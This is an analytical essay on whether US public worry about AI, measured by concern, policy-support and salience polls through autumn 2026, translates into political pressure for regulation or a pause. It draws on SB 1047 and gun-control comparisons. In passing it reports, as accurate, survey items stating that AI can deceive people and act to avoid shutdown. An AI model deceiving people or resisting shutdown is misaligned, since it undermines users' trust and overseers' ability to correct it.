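# High concern, low salience: does public worry about AI risk become a political priority?

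## What the polls measure: worry, support and importance

Public opinion on artificial intelligence became a political matter in the United States in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause, but pollsters began asking Americans about the idea, and majorities supported it. Majorities have also continued to say that AI worries them and that the government should regulate it.

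Advocates of a pause, a temporary or conditional halt to the development of more powerful AI systems, take these answers as a mandate. Sceptics mostly accept the numbers but doubt that they matter much politically. A voter can worry about AI all year and still choose a senator based on grocery prices, and a senator who knows this has little reason to act on the worry.

Each side can cite polls, and polls that seem to disagree can all be right. In the weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the share of Americans who called something related to AI important was 91%, 35%, 30% or 1%, depending on who asked and how.

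### Concern, policy support and salience

*Concern* is the share of people who say they are worried about AI when a pollster asks them about it. In a recent poll, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a partnership between the Associated Press news agency and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly". This question measures a fairly mild form of concern, because people can think AI is developing too quickly without being very worried about it.

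*Policy support* is the share of people who favour a particular measure when a pollster describes it to them, and it depends a lot on the description. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults on 24–27 September and found 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI even if the standards slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The question mentioned slower development, which makes the answers more informative than if it had asked only about safety, but it left out other drawbacks that an opponent would raise in a campaign.

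*Salience* is how much an issue weighs with people against other issues, especially when they vote. No question about AI alone can measure it, because nothing else is competing for the answer. The pollster has to bring in rivals, and there are several ways to do so:

- Respondents can rate each issue on a list. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, a Pew Research Center report, found 84% of registered voters rating the economy "very important" to their midterm vote.
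- They can pick a single winner. Reuters/Ipsos asked registered voters on 28–31 August which issue would count most in their decision, and 47% named the cost of living, according to EconoTimes' *October Poll Finds Economy and Living Costs Nearly Tied for U.S. Midterms* (2026).
- They can answer with no list at all and name whatever comes to mind.

One survey can ask about importance, worry and support. On 2–5 October, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,381 registered voters an open question about the most important issue, then whether AI was advancing too quickly or too slowly, and then whether regulation of AI should increase or decrease. A respondent could answer "inflation", "too quickly" and "increase" without contradiction.

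### Four figures from autumn 2026

The 91% who considered AI guardrails important come from the same Quinnipiac poll. This figure does not measure salience, because respondents did not have to rank guardrails against issues such as the cost of rent. AP-NORC's September poll, in which eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, has a similar limitation. The alternatives, as Labow describes them, were other aims of AI policy, such as protecting workers or promoting innovation. A person who never thinks about AI when voting can still hold a firm view on which of these aims should come first.

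The 35% does compare AI with other issues. AP-NORC surveyed 1,119 adults on 8–12 October about what mattered to their midterm vote, and EconoTimes reported that 35% counted AI among the most important issues, against 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. The margin of sampling error was 3.9 percentage points. Respondents could choose as many issues as they liked, so they could include AI without leaving out another issue. The five percentages add up to 337, which means the average respondent chose more than three of the five. The poll also did not measure how strongly any one issue affected a person's vote.

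The 35% may describe registered voters only, rather than all adults. *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (EconoTimes, 15 October 2026), apparently on the same survey, reported 62% for the Iran war among all adults, two points below the later figure. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

The 30% is the share of registered voters in Gallup's 1–19 October poll who rated data-center construction "extremely important" to their vote for Congress. EconoTimes gives 47% for the situation in Iran on the same measure. When Gallup asked a question of this type in the 2018 midterms, "extremely important" was the highest of four options, above "very", "moderately" and "not that important", which makes it a harder test than AP-NORC's. But the question also concerns a different subject. People have reasons to oppose a data center, such as its size and heavy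 electricity use, that have nothing to do with what its computers are doing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed building an AI data center in their own community and 21% supported it. Some of those opponents presumably fear AI as well, but the 30% does not distinguish such people from those worried about their power bills, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the share of voters moved by AI risk.

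The 1% comes from Gallup's long-running open question about the country's most important problem. The closest category to AI in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table is "advancement of computers/technology", which stood at 1% in both August and September.

Going from 35% to 1% looks like a collapse, and sceptics can present it as one. But other issues fall steeply as well when the list disappears:

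| Issue | Among the most important to the vote (AP-NORC, 8–12 October, from EconoTimes) | Most important problem, unprompted (Gallup, September) |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 85% | 11% ("economy in general") |
| Cost of living | 84% | 13% |
| Health care | 69% | 3% |
| Iran war | 64% | 7% ("war in the Middle East") |
| AI | 35% | 1% ("advancement of computers/technology") |

Health care also drops, from 69% to 3% on the open question. Yet *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists it among voters' top three priorities in Gallup's October poll, with the economy and the Iran war. So an issue can get a tiny share on the open question even when many voters say they care about it. AI's drop is steeper, though rounding makes any exact ratio meaningless for a figure as small as 1%.

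How high each issue scores depends heavily on the question format, but the ranking depends on it much less. AI comes last of these five issues in both columns, far behind the economy and the cost of living. This ranking is stronger evidence for the sceptics than the 1% figure alone.

### How Gallup's question works

Gallup interviewers telephone a random sample of adults and ask, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" They offer no list of answers, and Gallup later sorts the responses into categories. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) surveyed 1,200 adults in July, and its *Values and Beliefs* (2026) surveyed 1,001 in May.

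People may name more than one problem, which is why the rows for September add up to 133%. The average respondent gives fewer than one and a half answers, so a person's third or fourth concern will usually go unrecorded. In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a brief on the public's priorities for the coming year, 1,146 adults could list up to five problems that they wanted the government to work on. AI did not reach the top ten, the lowest of which, taxes, was named by 13%. The poll dates from December 2025, before the election year began, but it suggests that the low figure for AI is not simply due to Gallup's respondents naming so few problems.

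Gallup's table has no separate row for AI. The 1% in the technology row may include complaints about smartphones or social media, and some answers prompted by AI may be counted in other rows. Someone who says "jobs" because a chatbot has replaced their department may be counted under unemployment, which was also at 1% in September, and someone angry about electricity prices may be counted under the cost of living. Others may be in the catch-all row for other non-economic problems, at 5%. If every answer in the technology, unemployment and catch-all rows had been about AI, the total would have been 7%. The true figure is surely well below that, although answers counted under the cost of living could add to it.

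The figure in this row has barely changed. From November 2025 to September 2026, it was 1% in December, April, August and September, and less than half a percent in the other seven months. August and September are the only two consecutive months at 1%, but too few respondents are involved to establish a trend. In Gallup's July survey, the row represented about three of 1,200 respondents, after weighting. In a sample of 1,000, five or six are enough for the table to show 1%.

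Abortion and gun control are also at the bottom of Gallup's table with AI. In September, abortion was at 1% and gun control at less than half a percent. Yet each has what political scientists call an issue public, the minority of voters who care enough about one issue to follow it and vote on it, and American politicians pay close attention to both groups. Gallup's table doesn't show these groups, so it could also miss an issue public for AI. Evidence for one would have to come from another source.

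### Importance and being a problem

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien made a more basic criticism in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, a 2005 article in *Electoral Studies*. Researchers had long used answers to the most important problem question to measure salience. Wlezien objected that the question mixes how important an issue is to people with whether it is currently a problem. Peace matters a great deal to most voters, for example, but in peacetime hardly anyone names war as the country's main problem. Wlezien compared answers about the economy and foreign affairs with how things were going in each area. He concluded that much of the change in the answers over time reflected changing conditions, so they were a poor guide to whether people had come to care more or less.

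In Gallup's polling from February 2009, during the financial crisis, 86% of Americans named an economic problem, and 7% rated economic conditions excellent or good. In January 2020, only 10% named an economic problem, and 62% rated conditions excellent or good. The economy probably mattered to voters about as much in 2020 as in 2009 and was doing better. If the share naming an economic problem measured importance, the economy would have lost nearly nine tenths of its importance to voters in eleven years.

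An issue's share of answers can also fall while the issue gets worse, because other problems crowd it out. In July 2020, unemployment was above 10%, but only 9% of respondents named an economic problem because the pandemic and that summer's protests over race dominated the answers.

Wlezien's distinction matters more for AI than for most issues because so much of the worry is about the future, while the question is about a problem facing the country *today*. Someone who expects AI to wipe out their profession in five years, or who thinks there is a real chance of humans losing control of it, might reasonably answer "inflation" now and still give AI some weight when choosing a candidate. If so, the 1% understates how much AI matters to people, possibly by a lot.

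This is a reason to distrust the 1% as a measure of salience, but it is not evidence that salience is high. The figure would also be 1% if people had a mild opinion about AI and never thought about it except when a pollster called. Questions about importance to the vote avoid Wlezien's objection, since a voter can call the economy important in good times and bad. For AI, that leaves AP-NORC's 35% as the most direct of the four figures, although it relies on people to report accurately what decides their vote.

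## The case that the polls give a mandate to regulate or pause

Advocates of regulating or pausing AI development argue that doing so would be democratic as well as safer. Most Americans worry about AI, and most would like its development to slow down. Democrats and Republicans largely agree about this. A politician who votes to regulate or pause AI would therefore be following public opinion.

Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) to put this case to lawmakers. The think tank polls Americans about AI and campaigns for government oversight of it. In *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, which announced AIPI's first survey in 2023, Colson said that "there's a broad consensus among Americans that policymakers need to decide" the path of AI development. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman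 AI* (2025) claimed a "clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders" to go cautiously. *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, by the campaign group PauseAI, lists surveys of experts next to surveys of the public, which supports the view that the public's worry is reasonable. In one of the expert surveys, from 2022, AI researchers put the chance of "really bad outcomes (such as human extinction)" at 14% on average, with a median of 5%.

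Some legislators already make this argument. In 2024, when the California assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had four AI bills before the legislature, KQED quoted her as saying of protection from AI's risks, "This is polling at astronomical rates."

### Worry and speed

There is solid evidence that the public is worried about AI. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In the latest survey, of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, a narrow majority of 52% were more concerned, while 9% were more excited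 and 37% felt both equally. Concern is higher when polls ask about graver dangers. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival.

On speed, advocates most often quote AIPI's first poll, in which YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters on 18–21 July 2023 and found 72% for slowing AI development down and 8% for speeding it up. That ratio depends partly on the choices available. According to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a roundup of that year's surveys, the pollster Public First also offered "around the same pace", which 39% chose, while 33% wanted to slow down and 11% to accelerate. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, also using 2023 data, reports that 49% thought development too fast and 30% thought the pace fine. These surveys suggest that few people in 2023 wanted AI to go faster,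 and that roughly a third to a half wanted it slower when they could choose the status quo. By September 2026, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing "too quickly", even with "about the right pace" on offer, so the advocates' claim of a majority is better founded now than when Colson first made it.

The evidence for his claim about party was stronger. In the July 2023 poll, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten the human race's existence. Two years later, Pew found 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026).

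### A pause, and a ban on superintelligence

Polling first showed support for a pause within two weeks of the open letter of March 2023. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause over fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of the respondents, 69% supported a pause (41% strongly and 28% somewhat) and 13% opposed it.

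A pause required by law is less popular than a voluntary pause by laboratories. AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes*, from the July 2023 survey, reported that about half of voters favoured a legally mandated pause and a quarter opposed it. Republicans favoured it by two to one.

The Future of Life Institute's survey covered superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The consulting firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", with a note that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks, and rated a list of reasons for and against building it. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% said such AI should never be developed, and another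 34% would allow it only after proof that people could keep it safe and under control. Separately, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe.

The 64% figure is defensible, but the institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed more than the poll supports. "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence," he said in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. His 95% is everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, so it includes people who were undecided or content with ordinary commercial development.

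A majority was still opposed a year later. In late September 2026, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", and 58% opposed companies building it, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. The drop from 64% isn't evidence of a decline, because the two polls asked different questions of different populations. In other polls that month, support depended heavily on the proposal. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported 68% support for a bill in Congress that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

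### Do people agree with whatever a pollster proposes?

Some survey respondents say yes to almost anything, a habit called acquiescence. People also become worried about a danger because the pollster has just mentioned it. In a second YouGov survey, of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April 2023, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, and a quarter were concerned about an alien invasion doing so. Before the survey mentioned any causes, only 43% had been concerned about the human race ending at all, yet 66% were later concerned about nuclear weapons ending it.

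The Future of Life Institute's survey has a similar oddity. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) ranks "regulation like software" third among the approaches to AI that drew most support, ahead of the immediate pause. At least 64% of respondents must therefore have supported each, so more than a quarter backed both a halt until AI is proven safe and treating AI like software, which companies mostly release without first proving it safe.

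Advocates can correctly reply that acquiescence inflates support only when a question asks about a single proposal. Respondents who have to choose between slower and faster, or between "never" and "as quickly as possible", cannot please the pollster by agreeing. The 64% who would forbid superhuman AI or make it wait for proof of control were choosing between several courses, so that result is better evidence than the 64% who said they supported a pause, even though the figures are identical. AP-NORC's question about pace also avoids the acquiescence problem.

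### Sponsors and wording: the polls on SB 1047

Much of the polling on AI policy comes from organisations that want a particular answer. AIPI exists to advocate regulation, and the Future of Life Institute published the letter that started the argument over a pause. Such sponsors can influence the results without falsifying anything, because they decide what respondents are told before answering.

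For the six-month pause, this made only a little difference. In its second survey, YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three questions. A version that didn't mention the letter got 57% support and 22% opposition. The original got 61% and 19%, and a version that added critics' claims of "enormous social and economic benefits" got 60% and 20%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 adults the same month, telling them only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. It estimated 51% support and 25% opposition. The first poll's 69% was therefore high, but supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one every time.

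SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, is a harder test because it had organised opponents. It would have required developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model to write safety plans to prevent mass casualties or damage. The state's attorney general could have sued them if they ignored those plans and their model did harm. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described the bill's safety tests and liability for catastrophes, then gave arguments from both sides. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), a rival poll promoted by the California Chamber of Commerce, followed a month later. Without giving any argument for the bill, it told respondents first that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in the state, then that disobeying "state bureaucrats" under the bill could cost a small startup tens of millions of dollars and that companies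 might leave California.

Wiener called this "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen", according to The American Prospect. The Chamber replied that it took the wording from the bill's language on penalties. But the bill did not cover startups that could not spend $100 million on a model, so the question was wrong about who would pay the penalties.

AIPI then wrote a poll with an opponent, Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. He and Colson agreed on the questions in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Their questions set out the bill's requirements, including the new state board that critics disliked, and the opponents' argument that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry.

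| Poll (2024) | Sample | What the question included | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests and liability; arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| California Chamber of Commerce, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | Fines on startups, bureaucrats, companies leaving; no argument in favour | 28% | 46% |
| Colson and Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | The bill's provisions; arguments that both men accepted | 62% | 25% |

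The jointly written poll's results were close to AIPI's own, with majority support among Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%). So on this bill, the supporters' polling was roughly right and the opponents' was not. Polls for the bill's co-sponsors found more support. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports 80% nationally and 77% in California.

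The Chamber's figure is still informative, because an advertising campaign against a bill doesn't have to be balanced. Even the jointly written poll suggests how far support could fall. After respondents heard more arguments from each side, 54% agreed with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When the pollsters named prominent people in each camp, such as AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for the bill and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi against it, the split was 48% to 33%. The lead shrank from 37 points to 15 within one interview, although the later questions asked which side people agreed with, so they aren't strictly comparable with the first.

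### The governor's veto

Both houses of the legislature had passed the bill easily. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, about two weeks after the jointly written poll. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) did not mention public opinion. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that a rule based on a model's cost and size could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was being used in a risky setting.

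Newsom's veto counts against the claim of a mandate if a mandate means that officials will suffer politically for not acting. After heavy lobbying from investors and a public appeal from Pelosi, he turned down a bill that most voters in his state supported when a pollster described it to them. Supporters doubted his stated reasons, and *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, attributed the decision to presidential ambitions. On that account, Newsom decided that disappointing the bill's supporters would hurt him less than disappointing its opponents. The veto doesn't undermine the claim if a mandate means only that officials have good democratic reason to act, and Newsom even conceded the bill's aim.

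AIPI's own July poll suggests why he might have. After twelve questions on the bill, AIPI asked respondents whether a state representative's support for SB 1047 would affect their vote. 47% said it would make no difference, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for that representative, and 16% said they would be less likely. Newsom's case is an imperfect test of electoral pressure, though, because term limits barred him from running for governor again.

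### How much thought lies behind the answers

Rethink Priorities found more support than opposition for a pause in its poll, but warned that answers on such an unfamiliar subject might be "pseudo-opinions", made up on the spot. It estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and that 4% considered it the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Support for regulation also varied between polls. In January 2023, Monmouth University found 55% in favour of a federal AI agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and found 70% in favour. Differences in how the two recruited respondents may explain some of the gap, but a settled opinion would probably not shift by 15 points.

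Advocates answer that people become more cautious as they learn more. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. YouGov likewise found in 2023 that 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

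This is less persuasive than it looks, because Bryson Gillette's test partly measured alarm about AI. It gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down. Both statements are accurate, but people already alarmed about AI are more likely to guess them right. The pattern also reversed when the firm grouped people by how they described their own knowledge. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people working in AI.

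A better reply is that voters can know what they want from a policy without understanding how it would work. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 74% supported requiring safety measures for advanced models and 20% were unsure. Support for a new state division to oversee compliance was lower, at 53%, and a third were unsure. Most people couldn't explain how the government approves drugs, but they still expect it to keep dangerous ones off the market. On this view, the polls support the general aim of making AI companies prove their systems are safe, and legislators can choose the means. Newsom and Wiener also agreed on this point.

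### Support that events or leaders could activate

Advocates have never claimed that AI decides many votes. AIPI said in its first release that AI was "currently less salient as a political issue than other topics" because its effects had so far been moderate. If that is the reason, salience should rise as the effects grow.

Advocates also argue that an accident, a wave of layoffs or a prominent candidate could quickly push AI up the agenda. Most people would not have to change their minds, because they already lean towards caution, and hardly anyone wants AI to go faster. Neither party is yet committed to opposing regulation or a pause, so a politician who moved early could win support from both. Political scientists call this latent opinion. It has little effect until something makes people act on it, but sensible politicians try to anticipate it. This is the advocates' best answer to the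 1% figure on Gallup's question, because they can accept the figure and dispute only how long it will last.

Agreement between the parties may not last either. In Pew's surveys, Republicans were more worried than Democrats from 2021 until the two drew level in 2025. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too quickly. The questions differ, and majorities of both parties gave that answer, but the gap suggests that Democrats are becoming the more cautious party. A leader who takes up the issue could widen the gap, because voters often judge a proposal by which party it comes from.

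The policies voters ask for may also depend on what brings AI to their attention. Overall concern in Pew's series has hardly changed since 2023, through three years of rapid progress in AI, but it fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64 and rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30. McClain and Park report that 73% of the younger group expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024. AI Impacts noted in 2023 that misinformation, automation and surveillance were more prominent in people's minds than loss of control over AI. If layoffs make AI a voting issue, the voters they mobilise may ask for retraining, unemployment pay or limits on replacing workers, all of which a candidate could promise without supporting a pause.

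## The case that low salience makes the polls a weak guide to strategy

In September 2023, AI Impacts reviewed about 28 surveys of American opinion from that year and found strong support for regulating AI. In one, by Ipsos, 75% thought unchecked development was the bigger risk, and 21% thought regulation slowing it down was. The same review, citing Gallup's most important problem question, reported that fewer than 1% of people considered AI the most important political issue. Sceptics accept both findings but argue that most of the 75% won't put pressure on politicians, so a campaign can't rely on them to do it.

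Many of these sceptics want AI regulated, and some would welcome a pause, but they disagree with advocates about how to get there. *Aim for Conditional AI Pauses*, a post by an anonymous researcher at an AI laboratory, favoured a pause triggered by tests of what a model can do, but opposed stirring up public pressure for one. The post was part of the *AI Pause Debate* (2023) on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, and the blogger Scott Alexander discussed it in *Pause For Thought* (2023). The researcher expected the public to demand a blanket ban, because a conditional pause is hard to explain in a slogan. The researcher also expected laboratories to turn to safety work that looked good, and thought a controversy could deadlock a legislature that might otherwise have acted. On this view, low salience is partly an advantage because it makes these outcomes less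 likely.

*Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* (Clare, 2023) drew a lesson from British housing. The Campaign to Protect Rural England helped shape a planning system that grants permission infrequently and often on onerous terms, without ever asking for a halt to housebuilding. Clare suggested that people worried about AI should demand safety audits, public risk reports and compensation for displaced workers, and let companies struggle to comply.

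### How salience turns opinion into policy

A politician loses a person's vote over AI only if that person knows what the politician did about it, thinks a rival would do better, and cares more about that difference than about everything else that separates the two candidates. A company whose profits depend on AI policy will lobby even if voters aren't paying attention.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied this imbalance in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which covers takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, as well as executive pay, which drew more public attention. When voters paid little attention, organised managers got to make the rules. Culpepper thinks their greater capacity to lobby and legislators' deference to them mattered more than campaign donations. The closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), concludes that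 "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

The veto of California's SB 1047 after heavy lobbying by investors fits this account well.

But more attention doesn't guarantee that the public gets its way. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes how Swiss business lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay but helped defeat an inheritance tax by arguing that it would kill small and medium-sized firms. The California Chamber of Commerce tried a similar argument about startups in its 2024 poll on SB 1047. Culpepper also notes that public attention is finite, so voters can discipline politicians on only a few issues at a time. His main hope for groups without money is media coverage, because governments respond when they think voters are paying attention.

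Suppose 1,000 people vote in a race between a candidate who favours regulating AI and one who opposes it. Although 700 of them favour regulation, only 40 choose a candidate based on AI, 30 who favour regulation and 10 who oppose it. Half of the 30 and half of the 10 would have voted the same way anyway. So 15 voters switch to the candidate who favours regulation and 5 switch to the opponent, a net gain of 10. Each switch adds a vote to one side and takes one from the other, so the margin moves by 20 votes, or 2 percentage points.

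That 2-point gain would decide a close race but not a safe seat. Of the 700, only the 30 affect the result. If the 40 had split 10 to 30 instead, the candidate would have lost 2 points by taking a position that 70% of voters agreed with.

### Background checks for gun buyers

Something like that reversed split is the usual explanation for why the Senate rejected wider background checks on gun buyers despite broad public support. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, polls found that about nine in ten Americans favoured background checks on all gun buyers. In April 2013, an amendment extending checks to sales at gun shows and online won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Fewer people opposed new gun laws than supported them, but more of the opponents would base their vote on the issue, and the National Rifle Association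 told them how their senators had voted.

The support was also weaker than the polls suggested. In 2016, Maine voters narrowly rejected wider background checks in a referendum, and Nevada voters approved them by less than one percentage point. If a nine-to-one majority can shrink that far, sceptics have reason to doubt that a two-to-one majority for pausing AI would survive a hard-fought campaign.

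The parallel is limited, though, because gun owners are a large group of voters, many of whom see owning a gun as part of who they are and as a constitutional right. Hardly anyone feels that way about unregulated AI, and few people in any poll want development to go faster. The opponents of AI regulation have money and lobbyists, so they are more like Culpepper's managers than the gun lobby. Advocates of regulation may have few committed voters, but their opponents probably have even fewer, so in the invented example a 30-to-10 split is more plausible for AI than 10 to 30.

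### Do people vote on the issues they call important?

Both sides assume that people who call an issue important are more likely to vote on it. Thomas Leeper and Joshua Robison tested this in two ways in *More Important, but for What Exactly?* (2020) and found little support for it.

They first used data on presidential elections between 1980 and 2008 from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Respondents had placed themselves and the candidates on scales for issues such as abortion and health insurance, and rated how important each issue was to them personally. If importance matters, being closer to a candidate on an issue should predict the vote more strongly among people who consider that issue important. Of 48 tests, 36 pointed in the expected direction, but only eight were statistically significant, compared with the two or three expected by chance alone.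 On average, the effect of being closer to a candidate was about 5 percentage points larger among people who rated the issue as more important.

Voters may adopt the views of a candidate they already like, which is a weakness of surveys like these. To avoid this problem, Leeper and Robison ran an experiment in December 2016. They asked a national sample about its views and priorities, and a week later 743 of them chose one candidate from each of five pairs of invented presidential candidates. The researchers had randomly assigned each candidate's party, background and positions on five issues. On immigration, carbon trading and a Pacific trade deal, candidates' positions counted essentially the same whether or not people called the issue important. Positions seemed to count more among people who called the issue important for taxing the rich, and less for sending troops against the Islamic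 State, but neither difference was statistically significant. Sharing a party with the respondent raised a candidate's chances by about 22 points.

This result weakens the polling evidence on both sides. AP-NORC's 35%, the advocates' most useful figure on salience, may be a poor guide to how many people will vote on AI, but a low rating can't show that AI won't affect votes either. Good Authority's *What voters say is important doesn't actually affect their vote* (2024) applies the same conclusion to open questions and rankings. That goes somewhat beyond the two studies, which tested only ratings of personal importance, although Leeper and Robison cite earlier work that found little effect for problems people considered important to the country.

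The study also offers advocates some encouragement, because agreement on issues had a small effect on votes generally, including among people who didn't rate the issue highly. Suppose that nobody in the invented electorate votes mainly on AI, but the issue changes the votes of 2% of the people on each side of it. Then 14 voters switch to the candidate who favours regulation and 6 switch away, which moves the margin by 1.6 points, nearly as much as before. In this version the size of the majority matters a great deal. But voters have to know where the candidates stand, which Leeper and Robison's respondents could read on the screen and which many voters in a real race would not know about AI.

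Leeper and Robison's results don't rule out an issue public for AI, since they acknowledge that a fixed list may miss the issue a given voter cares about most. Ryan and Ehlinger (2023) used a new method to identify issue publics and concluded that they exist but are small. *A Choice‐Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate* (Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan, 2020) inferred which issues matter to people from their choices instead of asking them. A similar study on AI would inform this dispute more than another poll on whether people are worried.

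### Working with insiders

If few voters will punish a politician over AI, one option is to persuade the politician directly. This is an insider strategy, as opposed to an outsider strategy of mobilising the public to put electoral pressure on politicians. The policy writer Anton Leicht has argued for something close to the insider strategy since 2025. He warned in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that trying to create mass concern and organise it into a constituency would make the policy debate worse.

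In 2026, Leicht applied the argument to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposing a moratorium on building data centers. He argued in *Press Play To Continue* that ideas backed by the populist left and the populist right seldom win over the moderates needed for 60 votes in the Senate. Moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the bill within hours. The steps Leicht prefers do not depend on mass protest. He would begin with transparency rules and whistleblower protection, then build up independent auditing of AI companies, and legislate further only on the faults that auditors find.

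Advocates of public campaigning have a good reply in Culpepper's own findings. If business does best when the public isn't paying attention, an insider strategy means competing with AI companies where they are strongest. Once SB 1047 reached the governor, its opponents had to persuade only him. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the field may need a broader base to get what it wants. However, Culpepper notes that powerful Danish unions have also done well in quiet politics. AI safety groups have expertise to offer officials, but nothing like a union's membership.

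The two strategies could also help each other. Holly Elmore, who argued for public advocacy in the EA Forum debate, thought that protests would make insiders' requests look moderate and give companies a reason to grant them. The anonymous researcher agreed that this had worked for other causes, but only where the right policy was fairly simple. Leicht objected that a radical demand helps moderates only if they share its goal, and he saw no moderate in Congress offering a gentler version of a pause. This test seems too narrow, since a loud demand for a pause might make measures like his own programme of transparency and audits easier to accept.

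One of Leicht's readers also objected to the insider strategy on moral grounds, saying that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide who hears about the greatest risk to their families. Leicht replied that he welcomed democratic engagement and opposed only "building and incubating" it for strategic reasons.

Insiders can also speak openly. Gabriel Alfour devised a plan for the campaign group ControlAI to tell lawmakers plainly about extinction risk. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), he blames other policy organisations for worrying about persuasion and respectability when most lawmakers and members of the public have never heard the basic argument. If he is right, some of the indifference that sceptics treat as fixed exists because people haven't heard that argument.

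### Preparing laws for a moment of attention

Campaigners can also cope with low salience by having a bill ready for when attention arrives. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* was early in urging people worried about advanced AI to prepare for the next scare, without becoming fear-mongers, after Microsoft's Bing Chat behaved erratically and caused a furore in the press. Gun law offers some support. In June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed stricter checks on buyers under 21, though the law was much narrower than the amendment that had failed nine years earlier.

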